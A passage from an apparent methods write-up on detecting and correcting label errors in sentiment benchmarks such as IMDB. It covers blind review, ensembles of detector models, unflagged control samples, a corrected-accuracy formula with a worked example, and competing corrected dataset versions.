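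Blind checking only partly prevents a model from biasing the corrections. Reviewers who see neither the original label nor the model's can't be swayed by the model's answer, and Brunello and colleagues likewise hid the tested models' outputs from their reviewers. But when a model selects which entries people read, blind checking doesn't help them find errors in the entries that weren't selected. Brunello and colleagues' reviewers read every entry, which avoids the problem entirely but is practical only for a small dataset.

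Using several unrelated models finds more of those errors. Nahum and colleagues found that detection improved as they added models and prompts, but they averaged the models' probabilities, so a flag from only one model could be lost. Reading every item that at least one model flags with high confidence is a better way to reduce bias. The models also need to differ substantially. Language models tend to miss the same IMDB reviews, so a dozen of them may add little, and a different kind of classifier may add more.

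Unflagged controls are the strongest reply, because they include errors that every model overlooked. They can also correct a score, not just an error rate. Call a model's net gain the number of relabeled items on which it gives the new label, minus the number on which it gives the old one:

> corrected accuracy = measured accuracy + (net gain on flagged items + net gain in the sample × unflagged items ÷ sample size) ÷ all items

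The invented classifier has a net gain of 280 − 48 = 232 on the flagged errors, which would raise its score by 0.93 points. Suppose it resembles the model that did the flagging and gives the new label on only 8 of the 20 errors in the sample of unflagged reviews. That is a net loss of 4, which scales up to a loss of 47 across all the unflagged reviews. The full correction is then 0.74 points, so correcting only the flagged reviews would overstate the classifier's score by 0.19 points. With 2,000 controls, the margin of error is about 0.4 points, which is small enough to rule out a large bias but too large to measure this one.

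Controls whose labels are known to be right, such as the 213 correct logic translations, show how often the procedure makes correct labels wrong.

### Corrected sentiment datasets and their use

Several partly corrected versions of sentiment datasets exist. Klie and colleagues archived a version of IMDB with 499 changed labels. Chong and colleagues released the evaluation data from their work, in which screened workers rechecked IMDB and Amazon reviews. Barnes and colleagues published a collection of hard sentences that is also free of the labels they considered wrong, but it can't replace the original test sets because it contains only difficult cases.

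Researchers seem to use corrected labels mainly to study label errors. The recent IMDB and SST-2 scores, including GPT-4's 96.40%, are all measured against the original labels. Even studies of label errors often treat the original labels as correct. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) tests detection methods on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews, among other data. It creates wrong training labels with crude rules, such as labeling any review that contains "pleasant" as positive, and assumes the test labels have no errors.

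One obstacle is that the corrected versions disagree. The same classifier would get one score with the 499 changes applied and another with the 183 correctable errors from the recheck fixed, and neither score would be comparable with fifteen years of published results. Reporting the score on the given labels alongside the corrected score would allow comparison with those results. To address the disagreement between versions, a release would have to include the individual votes and mark which items a model had flagged and which came from a random sample, so that others could apply their own rule for what counts as an error.
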